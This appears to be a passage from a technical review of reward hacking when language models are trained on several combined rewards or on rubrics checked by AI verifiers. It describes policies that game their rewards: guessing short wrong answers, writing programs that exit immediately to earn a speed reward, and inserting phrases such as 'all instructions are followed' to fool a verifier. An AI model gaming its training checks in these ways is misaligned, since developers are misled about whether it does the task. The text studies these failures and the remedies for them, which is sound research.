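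Their own method makes the policy avoid words that would be out of place in the reward model's training data. They had found that the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9 per cent of comparisons when answers stayed within that data, but on only 58.1 per cent when answers fell outside it. The method achieved the highest gold reward with all three proxy sizes.

This is a limited test of Moskovitz and colleagues' idea, because Dai and colleagues constrained a single reward instead of balancing several, and they had an interest in showing that their own method was better. Even so, the drift in gold reward is a weakness of fixed stopping points. A developer would need to repeat the outside evaluation during training, because the proxy score alone would appear stable.

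### Pictures with the right objects and no background

A clear recent example of a measure that leaves out a quality comes from image generation. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained diffusion models, which produce a picture by gradually removing noise. One reward was GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions.

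Models trained on GenEval alone drew the right objects but often left the background empty or very simple. GenEval scored the objects correctly but does not measure scenery. Adding HPS, a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures, made the scenes richer and more natural while the objects remained correct.

HPS can also be exploited when it is the only reward. Models trained on human-preference rewards tended to repeat the styles, colours and layouts that earned high scores. The two rewards may work well together partly because a picture that exploits one does not usually score highly on the other.

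In a larger test, the researchers added CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches the text, and gave the three rewards equal weight. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Each score in the third column comes from a different model, trained only on the reward in that row.

| Reward | Before training | Trained on this reward alone | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
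| GenEval | 0.201 | 0.976 | 0.924 |
| HPS | 0.175 | 0.364 | 0.313 |
| CLIP | 0.228 | 0.303 | 0.277 |

One model trained on all three rewards achieved 93 per cent of the single-reward models' gain on GenEval, 73 per cent on HPS and 66 per cent on CLIP. With an older and smaller model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, the shares were 71, 78 and 55 per cent. Some of the loss may come from less training on each dataset rather than from conflict between the rewards, because joint training divided its prompts equally among three datasets.

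These numbers show the drawback of adding measures more clearly than the benefit. Liang and colleagues show the richer backgrounds in sample pictures but do not measure them, and they don't give the HPS score of the model trained on GenEval alone. They also report that the extra reward only delayed reward hacking, which returned with long enough training, so they still recommend stopping early. A KL penalty slowed training, but pictures at the same level of reward had the same faults.

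The method uses a second network to predict how much reward an unfinished picture will earn. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.499 on GenEval when this network predicted each reward separately, but 0.424 when it predicted one combined value. The other two rewards were also lower with the combined value. Separate predictions therefore helped even though the policy was trained to improve a combination of the rewards.

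### Learning separate attributes and overall preferences together

Labels for individual qualities of text are scarcer than labels for overall preference. Choosing the better of two answers takes one decision, while scoring an answer for correctness, coherence and verbosity takes several. Reward models for individual qualities therefore tend to be less accurate.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tried to combine the benefits of preference labels and attribute scores in one network. They put two heads on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. One head learned from about 80,000 preferences, and the other learned to predict a score for each attribute. Training both heads also updated the network they shared.

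They tested the result on prompts from a different source than the training data, using PPO and best-of-n with n up to 405, a KL divergence of about 5 nats. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold score. The comparison included ODIN, which learns separate rewards for quality and length. Its gold score fell under PPO, so separating out one known bias was not enough. Another method keeps training the reward model to write text, and its gold score rose under PPO but fell in best-of-n.

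Averaging two separate networks, one for preferences and one for attributes, gave a gold score that rose steadily in both tests. In best-of-n, however, this pair did worse than the preference model alone because the weak attribute model made the average less accurate. Adding a measure can therefore reduce accuracy too much for the extra coverage to be worthwhile. The jointly trained model beat all the alternatives in both tests. In a separate comparison of scoring ability, joint training let a 7-billion-parameter model outperform a 70-billion-parameter baseline.

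Using the preference head's score alone worked about as well as averaging it with the attribute scores, so the policy did not need several rewards to benefit from the attributes. This suggests that the attributes helped mainly during the reward model's training, by training the shared network to detect differences that overall preferences leave vague.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues explain this with a theorem, which says that an answer's average attribute score is at least

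c × (preference score) − ε,

where c and ε are constants. They conclude that a high preference score ensures respectable scores on the attributes. The theorem assumes that the two kinds of score are positively related on the whole, and it says little unless ε is small. If c is 1 and ε is 2, a preference score of 5 guarantees an attribute average of only 3, and an answer with a preference score of 4 could still have the better attributes. The guarantee also concerns the average, so an answer can meet it with excellent coherence and poor correctness.

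## How a second reward can displace the main task

Adding a reward can also make a model worse at the task it was already learning. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, a small Qwen model trained only for correctness worked through the problem in 205 tokens and got the right answer, 4. When trained for both correctness and brevity, the same model answered "1" in 8 tokens. Both rewards were accurate, since the answer was short and wrong. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, a study of when the sum of two accurate rewards teaches a model to drop the main task.

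### An easy action and a hard one

In the model, a policy chooses among three actions, one of which earns nothing. The easy action always earns the secondary reward, and the main-task action usually earns the main one. Each of these two actions has a probability η, called compatibility, of earning both rewards. Otherwise, the main-task action earns the main reward with probability ρ, called main-task success. The table shows the odds for η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9.

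| | Easy action | Main-task action |
|---|---|---|
| Earns both rewards | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Earns the main reward only | 0 | 0.81 |
| Earns the secondary reward only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Earns neither | 0 | 0.09 |
| Expected sum of the rewards | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Expected true value, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.83 |

The easy action has the higher sum because it never fails. Its lead of 0.09 equals the probability that the main-task action earns nothing. But if the main reward is really worth 0.9 and the secondary reward 0.1, the main-task action is more than four times as valuable.

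Li and colleagues proved that GRPO's probability of choosing the easy action approaches 1, whatever policy it starts from. The theorem assumes that η and ρ are both below 1 and that the aggregation rule is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two rewards doesn't change its result. The rule must also score one success above none, and two successes no lower than one.

In one calculation, the policy initially chose the main-task action 45 per cent of the time and the easy action 5 per cent. It chose the main-task action more often at first, so a developer who stopped watching early would have seen only improvement. The easy action then displaced it, reaching 99 per cent after about 10,200 updates.

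The proof covers a single prompt with two pass-or-fail rewards. It follows the average update instead of random samples, leaves out GRPO's clipping and KL penalty, and assumes that the easy action always earns the secondary reward. The result is also harmful only if the main reward matters enough. If the true weights are w₁ for the main reward and w₂ for the secondary one, the main-task action is better only when ρw₁ is greater than w₂, so someone who valued the two rewards equally would be right to prefer the easy action.

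### Why a smaller weight can fail

For ρ = 0.9, the secondary reward displaces the main task because the developer used the wrong weights. In the calculations with η = 0.1, weighting the main reward about 1.1 times as heavily as the secondary one was enough to prevent this.

On harder problems, GRPO can cancel the weight on a second reward, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a policy writes eight wrong answers to a hard problem and only one is short, the short answer gets an advantage of about 2.65, whether brevity has a weight of 1 or 0.001.

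Li and colleagues calculated how small the secondary weight has to be when no answer can earn both rewards. With ρ = 0.3 and a policy that starts out mostly doing the main task, the secondary weight must be below about a fifth of the main weight. With ρ = 0.2, even a thousandth of the main weight is too much. Training problems vary in difficulty, so a weight that is safe for most may still be too large for the hardest.

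### Experiments on mathematics and programming

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps. The main reward was for a correct final answer, and the secondary reward was for either an answer shorter than 200 tokens or a negative final answer. Only about 5 per cent of the problems have a negative solution, so rewarding negative answers imitates a flaw in a grader. The table gives pass@4, the share of held-out problems on which at least one of four answers was correct. The last row gives the results for the remedy described below.

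| Training reward | 1.7 billion, brevity | 1.7 billion, negative | 4 billion, brevity | 4 billion, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
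| Constraint on the secondary reward | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| Each reward normalised separately | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Secondary reward only for correct answers | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, nearly all the ordinary rules produced answers of about 9 tokens, a bare guess. With the negative-answer reward, most produced negative answers almost every time. Weighting the main task at 0.9 and the second reward at 0.1 protected the larger model from this, but in the smaller model every secondary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually failed.

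The untrained models' scores are a poor baseline. Answers were limited to 512 tokens, and the untrained models' answers averaged 479 and 497, so many must have hit the limit before reaching a result. This is why a 4-billion-parameter model that only guesses can score higher than the untrained one.

The guesses also had some value. After training with equal weights, 20.7 per cent of the larger model's answers were both short and correct, compared with 11.8 per cent after training for correctness alone. A developer who needs short answers would prefer the model that guesses, so whether guessing counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wants.

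Taking the lower of the two rewards also failed. The theorem does not apply to this method, because the method gives no reward for a short wrong answer. It probably failed because it also gives no reward for a long correct one. Only short correct answers earn a reward, and a policy that cannot yet solve problems briefly can earn it by guessing.

The constrained method required the secondary reward to average at least 0.5 and used a multiplier as that reward's weight. Once the policy met this requirement, the multiplier fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The policy still did not recover, probably because it no longer wrote any worked solutions for GRPO to reinforce.

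This was a harsh version of constrained training. If at least half of all answers must be negative and only 5 per cent of problems have a negative solution, accuracy cannot exceed about 55 per cent. The method also set no upper limit on the secondary reward, whereas Moskovitz and colleagues got their best results by holding both rewards near chosen levels.

Other models gave similar but less uniform results:

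- **Llama, 3 and 8 billion parameters, negative answers.** Equal weights reduced pass@4 from 0.939 and 0.926, the scores for correctness alone, to 0.081 and 0.075. The constrained and normalised methods did about as badly.
- **Llama, brevity.** Several rules led to bare guesses, but the constrained method kept accuracy on single answers above 0.6 on both models. With equal weights, the larger model learned to reason within the limit of 128 tokens.
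- **Qwen, 30 billion parameters.** With the brevity reward and equal weights, accuracy ended at 0.579, against 0.708 for correctness alone. With the negative-answer reward, it matched correctness-only training for most of the run and then collapsed to 0.044.

In the programming experiments, the main reward was for passing all the tests and the second was for speed. When any program that finished within 3 milliseconds earned the speed reward, both Qwen models learned to write programs that exit immediately. With the two rewards weighted equally, pass@4 fell to 0.000 for the smaller model and 0.108 for the larger one, compared with 0.325 and 0.593 when the models were trained for correctness alone. A limit of 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can meet, also reduced pass@4, to 0.096 and 0.350.

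A low starting accuracy can hide this failure. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model, tested on problems that were too hard for it, reached an accuracy of 0.201 when trained for correctness alone and 0.172 when trained for both correctness and brevity. Accuracy was only slightly lower with the brevity reward, but the median answer was 8 tokens long, so the model had almost stopped working through the problems.

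### Paying the second reward only for correct answers

The remedy of Li and colleagues, trust-anchored gating, treats one reward as the anchor and counts the other only when an answer has earned the anchor. With main reward P and secondary reward A, the combined reward is

P(1 + λA)/(1 + λ),

where λ is any positive number. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 at any length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. In the model above, this gives the easy action an expected reward of 0.10 and the main-task action 0.505.

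In the same simplified model as before, GRPO with the main reward as the anchor provably settles on the main-task action from any starting policy, for every λ > 0, as long as ρ > 0 and η < 1. The gate keeps the weights from cancelling because a short wrong answer is never worth more than a long wrong one, so GRPO has no difference to magnify.

With the brevity reward, gating gave the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a pass@4 of 0.581, against 0.220 for equal weights. Training for correctness alone gave a higher pass@4, 0.634, but answers averaged 310 tokens. With gating they averaged 175, or 44 per cent fewer. In programming, gating kept pass@4 above the correctness-only level or within about 0.01 of it, and with the 60-millisecond reward the programs ran about 10 to 15 per cent faster.

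Brevity reduced accuracy more on Llama. Gating gave accuracies of 0.657 and 0.627, compared with 0.766 for both models when only correctness was rewarded, so it had no clear advantage there over the constrained method.

Models trained with gating can also give short answers that are wrong. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 37 per cent of all answers were short and wrong after gated training, compared with 8 per cent after correctness-only training. These answers received no reward, but a policy that learns to write briefly on problems it can solve will probably also write briefly on those it cannot. Changing λ from 0.25 to 4 made little difference to the smaller model's accuracy, which stayed between 0.254 and 0.282.

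Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) had already recommended such a gate in *GDPO*, counting an easy reward only when a harder one reaches a threshold, and they credit the idea to earlier researchers. They found that a model may pursue the easier reward whatever its weight, and that a gate protected the more important objective better than a larger weight did. Trust-anchored gating adds the convergence proof and a way to choose the anchor automatically.

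### Choosing the main reward

To choose the anchor, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward for 300 steps. They measure how far each copy has moved, using KL divergence per token on the copy's own answers, and pick the reward that caused the least movement. They reason that the starting model almost never uses an exploit, such as giving the same negative number every time, so a reward that leads to one moves the policy a long way.

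This method picked correctness every time. The copies trained on a secondary reward moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as those trained on correctness. The result depends on the direction of the measurement. Measuring the divergence on the starting model's answers made brevity appear to have moved the 4-billion-parameter model less than correctness had (0.15 against 0.68), because those answers hardly ever include a bare guess.

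The procedure can fail if the main task requires unusual behaviour. In the simplified model, a policy that starts out choosing an action with probability p and learns to choose it every time moves by −log p. If the starting model does the main task 1 per cent of the time and takes the easy route 20 per cent of the time, the movements are 4.6 and 1.6 nats, so the procedure picks the easy reward. The gate would then count correctness only for answers that had already earned the easy reward. The procedure could make a similar mistake with a format that the starting model already follows, since training on it would change little.

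Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement does not guarantee that a reward matches what people want, and that their method assumes a single main objective. A developer who knows which reward is the main one can skip the procedure and set the anchor by hand. But the gate then depends entirely on that reward, so a wrong answer that the correctness checker accepts also earns the brevity reward.

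### Moving weight towards the neglected reward

A gate needs a main reward, but some developers want to balance several rewards of similar importance. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the rewards' weights during training instead.

In one experiment, models trained on mathematics received equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. The format reward required a reasoning block followed by an answer block. The length reward gave full marks to any answer of up to 2,800 tokens. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together gained about 0.70, outweighing the 0.17 lost in accuracy. The policy had learned to write short, correctly formatted, wrong answers,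 which still earned the format and length rewards.

Their method, adaptive multi-reward projection, multiplies three signals for each reward:

- Shortfall: softplus(kₛ × (average of all rewards' mean scores − this reward's mean score))
- Volatility: 1 + λ × (standard deviation / mean score)
- Progress: softplus(−kₚ × recent change in the mean score)

Here softplus(x) is log(1 + eˣ), a smooth function that is always positive, and λ, kₛ and kₚ are settings. The method then scales the three products so that the weights average 1. A reward gets more weight if its scores are low, unstable or not improving.

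Suppose that all three rewards are pass-or-fail, that accuracy averages 0.3 while format and length each average 0.9, and that none of these averages is changing. With kₛ = 5 and λ = 1, the weights are about 2.60 for accuracy and 0.20 for each of the others. A wrong answer that passes on format and length then earns 0.40, and a correct answer that fails on both earns 2.60. With a weight of 1 each, the wrong answer would earn 2 and the correct answer 1.

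Yuan and colleagues compared this with fixed weights and with an earlier method that favours the rewards improving fastest. The table gives percentage scores for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over three sets of competition and test problems.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal and fixed | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
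| Favouring fast improvement | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| Adaptive | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Only the adaptive weights in the table improved on the untrained model's accuracy. But they gave the lowest average score of any trained model, because their format and length scores were each about 25 points below those for fixed weights. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need long reasoning, and an answer that reaches the 3,000-token limit loses the length reward and often leaves its answer block unfinished. This result is good for someone who wants correct solutions, but it is hardly a better balance. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy rose from 15.9 to 18.6 per cent while the other scores barely fell.

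A fixed preference for accuracy was not enough. With weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length, the Qwen model's accuracy was 45.9 per cent. Under those weights, a wrong answer that meets the format and length requirements earns 1.5, the same as a correct answer that fails both. Accuracy was 57.4 per cent when the adaptive method used this ratio only as its starting point, and 60.2 per cent when it kept the ratio as a preference throughout training.

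The researchers saw the same problem in answers with citations. One model cited the passage containing the answer, the name Rob Davies, but its response described a government department without naming him. With a Llama model, adaptive weights raised the average correctness score on two question sets from 37.4 to 65.7 and the citation score from 81.0 to 85.4. Gains on open-ended prompts were under one point, and the same reward model was used to train the model and score those answers.

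These results mostly come from single training runs. Yuan and colleagues tried 12 settings on mathematics, and average accuracy ranged from 54.5 to 60.7 per cent. Their main result comes from the best setting, so it is probably somewhat optimistic. Even the worst setting beat fixed weights by a wide margin, but the comparison includes no gate and no model trained on accuracy alone, so it does not establish whether adapting the weights worked better than ignoring format and length.

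### Giving every reward the same influence

A reward can also dominate because its scores vary more. GRPO normally adds the rewards and then normalises the total. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) showed that when rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's standard deviation is √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy hardly learns from the first reward.

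MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

advantage = sum over rewards of (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Both correlations are then 0.71. Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO was asked to translate into Chinese, 68.7 per cent of its outputs were not in Chinese, because text in the wrong language scored highly on the readability measure. With MO-GRPO, 5.6 per cent were in the wrong language, compared with 14.7 per cent before training. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, compared each trained model's translations with the untrained model's. It preferred the MO-GRPO model's 71.7 per cent of the time and the GRPO model's 33.2 per cent.

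Repairing the readability measure worked almost as well. With a large penalty added for output in the wrong language, ordinary GRPO won 71.5 per cent of comparisons and MO-GRPO won 74.0 per cent. Giving rewards equal influence can also prevent learning. When one reward favoured long answers and the other favoured answers close to a reference length, MO-GRPO barely changed either score.

GDPO, from Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, also normalises each reward separately, but for a different reason. Take two answers scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer earns neither reward, ordinary GRPO gives the two answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, whether the other earns one reward or both. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the other earns both, so satisfying both rewards counts for more. On AIME competition problems, Liu and colleagues report accuracy gains over GRPO of up to 6.3 per cent for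 one model and 2.3 per cent for another, with more answers within the length limit. In one mathematics run, correctness began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO.

These gains seem to conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, who found that MO-GRPO collapsed in all four mathematics settings and all four programming settings on the two smaller Qwen models. They did not test GDPO, which adds a step that normalises the advantages over the whole batch. Because each group's advantages already average zero, this step only divides them all by a common number. It cannot change which of two answers to a prompt gets more credit, so GDPO probably has the same weakness.

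A group of eight answers shows the problem. Six are long and correct, one is long and wrong, and one is short and wrong.

| Answer | Rewards added, then normalised | Each reward normalised, then added |
|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Short and wrong | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Long and wrong | −2.65 | −2.11 |

Separate normalisation gives the short wrong answer more than four times as much credit as a correct one, because it equalises the rewards' scales but not how hard they are to earn. Correct answers are common in this group, so each scores only slightly above the average for correctness, while the only short answer scores far above the average for brevity.

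Compatibility is another condition that differs. The theorem about symmetric rules does not cover MO-GRPO, which handles each reward separately. In calculations with groups of eight and ρ = 0.9, Li and colleagues found that MO-GRPO could keep the main-task action when η was above 0.18, but only if the policy started close enough to it. When ρ was 0.8, η had to be above 0.49. A second reward is therefore safer when the model already succeeds at the main task most of the time and most good answers earn the second reward anyway, as can happen with a reward for correctly formatted tool calls.

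Yuan and colleagues also ran GDPO with equal weights, and its accuracy was 52.5 per cent, well above ordinary GRPO's 37.5 but still below the untrained model's 55.9. PPO with equal weights reached 54.3 per cent, so GRPO's way of normalising the total probably caused much of the drop in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues' length limit of 2,800 tokens left room for most correct solutions. Li and colleagues' limit was 200 tokens, and only about a quarter of the correct answers from the 4-billion-parameter model trained for correctness were that short. This difference fits the calculations, but neither group tested the effect of the limit by varying it on the same model.

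## Rubrics with many criteria, checked by a panel of three judges

The experiments on second rewards combined two or three measures and used the same ones for every prompt. A rubric is a longer list of criteria for a single prompt. Each criterion has a weight, and a judge decides, yes or no, whether an answer meets it. Developers use rubrics to train models on open-ended questions in fields such as medicine, where there is often no answer key. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified the 12,956 criteria for 500 medical prompts, about 26 per prompt.

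The reward is the share of the total weight that an answer earns:

reward = (weight of desired features present + weight of faults avoided) / total weight.

Suppose that someone asks how to treat a small burn, and the rubric has three criteria:

- The answer says to cool the burn under running water and to take off any rings (weight 5).
- The answer says that ice can damage the skin (weight 3).
- The answer recommends butter (a fault, with weight 2 for avoiding it).

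The answer "Hold the burn under cool running water" avoids butter but doesn't fully meet either of the other two criteria, so it earns 2/10 = 0.2, the same as a blank answer. A judge that overlooks the requirement about rings gives it 0.7. If the judge also counts the advice to use water as an implied warning about ice, the answer earns 1.0. Researchers often call a judge that checks answers against criteria a verifier.

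Some developers use a stricter rule. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), an answer earns 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. Early in the experiments, the policy wrote lines such as "all instructions are followed" that could mislead the verifier. The researchers trained a better verifier and added two criteria to every rubric to check for such tricks. They report that these changes solved the problem, but a developer can add such a criterion only for a trick that someone has thought of.

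### One judge for training, three for checking

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how much of a rising rubric score reflects real improvement. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini was the weak verifier and gpt-oss-120b was the strong one. Each verifier provided the reward for one medical run and one science run.

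Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the policy's answers to 300 test prompts per domain. These scores never influenced training. The panel used the same rubrics and grading instructions as the verifier, so any difference between the panel's scores and the verifier's came from the judges.

The researchers looked at new credits, which are criteria that the verifier marked as met at one check but not at the check before. They defined the exploitation rate as

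weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits.

Suppose the verifier newly credits 100 criteria of equal weight, and all three panel judges reject 40 of them while two of the three reject another 15. The exploitation rate is 40 per cent because it counts only unanimous rejections. A majority vote would give 55 per cent. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore call their rates lower bounds, but this is true only if unanimous rejections are correct, and Kohli's nine judges were sometimes unanimously wrong.

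The next table gives the results. The two middle columns compare each verifier with the panel's majority vote on fixed answers from the untrained model.

| Domain and verifier | Agreement with the panel (%) | Criteria wrongly credited (%) | Exploitation rate during training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | Rose from 39 to 65 |
| Medicine, gpt-oss-120b | 92.1 | 4.8 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
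| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8 | 19.8 | Rose from 63 to 75 |
| Science, gpt-oss-120b | 92.1 | 5.5 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

Accuracy on fixed answers ranked the verifiers correctly but gave little idea of how large the problem was. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about a tenth of medical criteria before training, and by the end of training the panel rejected about two thirds of its new credits. The policy's medical score from the panel rose from 0.246 to 0.379 in the first 250 steps, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. With policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

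The rate can rise for a less worrying reason. Once a policy stops improving, few new credits reflect real progress, so the verifier's random mistakes make up more of them. This may explain part of the rise, but the answers also got worse on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians wrote the rubrics. With the weak verifier, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 and stayed near there. Each configuration ran only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

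*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in newer Qwen policies, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the single outside judge. This group also includes researchers from Scale AI. On difficult HealthBench prompts, the outside judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240, then declined, while the verifier's score climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the outside judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

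Their remedy leaves a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that a stock phrase that satisfies one criterion does not earn a reward every time. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable. Leaving out half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's average outside score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science. This slowed the decline without stopping it, and the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

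Near-duplicate criteria weaken this method. If a rubric states one requirement twice and each copy has a 50% chance of being removed, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results when they removed similar criteria together.

### How far the panel agrees with experts

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels per domain. They measured agreement with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights recognising passes and failures equally. The three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, about as high as agreement between human graders in similar work. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

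The strong verifier, gpt-oss-120b, scored 80.2 and 80.1, so it agreed with the experts as well as the panel members did. The panel may therefore be wrong about some of the 15 to 28 per cent of the verifier's new credits that count as exploitation. The three panel members do not seem to be independent, since their unanimous verdict scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, slightly below the best single member in each domain. If they were independent, they would probably be right when all three contradicted the verifier.

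This comparison used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which was trained to score well with a verifier, and a different set of rubrics. It supports using the panel as a general grader, but it is weaker evidence about how well the panel grades answers from a policy trained to earn a reward.

### Three kinds of wrong credit

Over the four runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 new credits. The weak verifier had given about seven times as many of them as the strong one. The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe each mistake in a sentence and a smaller model sort the descriptions. They fell into three kinds, shown here with the example of the burn:

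- **Partial credit (36.0 per cent).** A criterion requires both water and the removal of rings, and the verifier accepts an answer that mentions only water.
- **Reading in what is missing (34.6 per cent).** The answer never warns about ice, but the verifier infers the warning from the advice to use water.
- **Loose matching (29.4 per cent).** A criterion requires twenty minutes of cooling, and the verifier accepts any advice about cooling.

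These proportions hardly changed with the verifier, the domain or the stage of training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors reflect a basic limitation of checking rubrics rather than the blind spots of one model. Two verifiers are thin evidence for this, especially since both come from OpenAI, as does the model that described the mistakes. Verifiers can also make the same kinds of errors on different answers, so the similar proportions don't show whether adding verifiers would help.

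### When the rubric leaves out the faults

Even a perfect verifier can reward only what the rubric contains. To study this limit separately, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model to the medical policy trained with the strong verifier on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair of answers with the rubric and again without it.

The panel of three models reached a majority both with and without the rubric on 432 prompts. It preferred the trained model on 373 of these (86 per cent) when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 355 (82 per cent) when it didn't. On 304 prompts, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

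The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table gives the average ratings before and after training, on the medical prompts and on HealthBench.

| Quality | Medical prompts, before | Medical prompts, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
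| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The rubrics missed these losses because 90.2 per cent of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and clear formatting. Only 8.6 per cent went to avoiding errors and other faults. Faults are harder to list than facts, because nobody can anticipate every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

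During training, the share of weight earned for required content rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share earned for avoiding faults fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The gain in content added about 13 points to the total reward. Failing every criterion about faults would have lowered the total by only about 4 points.

Average length grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Conciseness fell the most, as the theory of omitted attributes would predict, because adding facts usually makes an answer longer. Answers also contained more false claims. When different checkpoints answered the same prompt, answers that scored higher on required content tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. The policy may therefore have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. These are correlations, and the researchers did not retrain with a more balanced rubric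 to test the explanation.

The instructions to the judges without a rubric probably also influenced the result. These judges had to pay special attention to false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalises exactly what the trained policy did. No doctors compared the pairs of answers, so it is unclear how often they would have preferred the untrained model.

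HealthBench also shows that an outside benchmark can have the same gaps as a rubric. Its rubrics give 76.1 per cent of their weight to required content. This policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to about 0.31, but the judges without a rubric rated its final answers to the benchmark slightly worse overall than the untrained model's.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared all four runs and found that the overall rating fell less with the stronger verifier. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the falls were 1.65 and 0.31. They propose giving faults more weight, adding criteria for particular faults, or updating rubrics during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in rubrics before training begins.

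Measuring a missing quality directly can also help. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues trained a policy on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A length penalty cut the average answer from about 3,900 to 1,800 characters without lowering the HealthBench score.

### A stopping signal that needs no panel

Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised the self-internalisation gap, which a developer can calculate from the policy's own probabilities. The developer shows the policy the rubric and samples ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The next step is to calculate how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

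gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it.

If the two averages are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3, so seeing the rubric makes each token about 1.35 times as likely on (geometric) average. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. The size of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between answering with the rubric and answering without it.

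The answers written with the rubric are a useful target because they are good even before training. When the untrained model saw the medical rubrics, the panel gave it 0.75, about twice the best score the policy reached when trained with the weak verifier and not shown the rubric.

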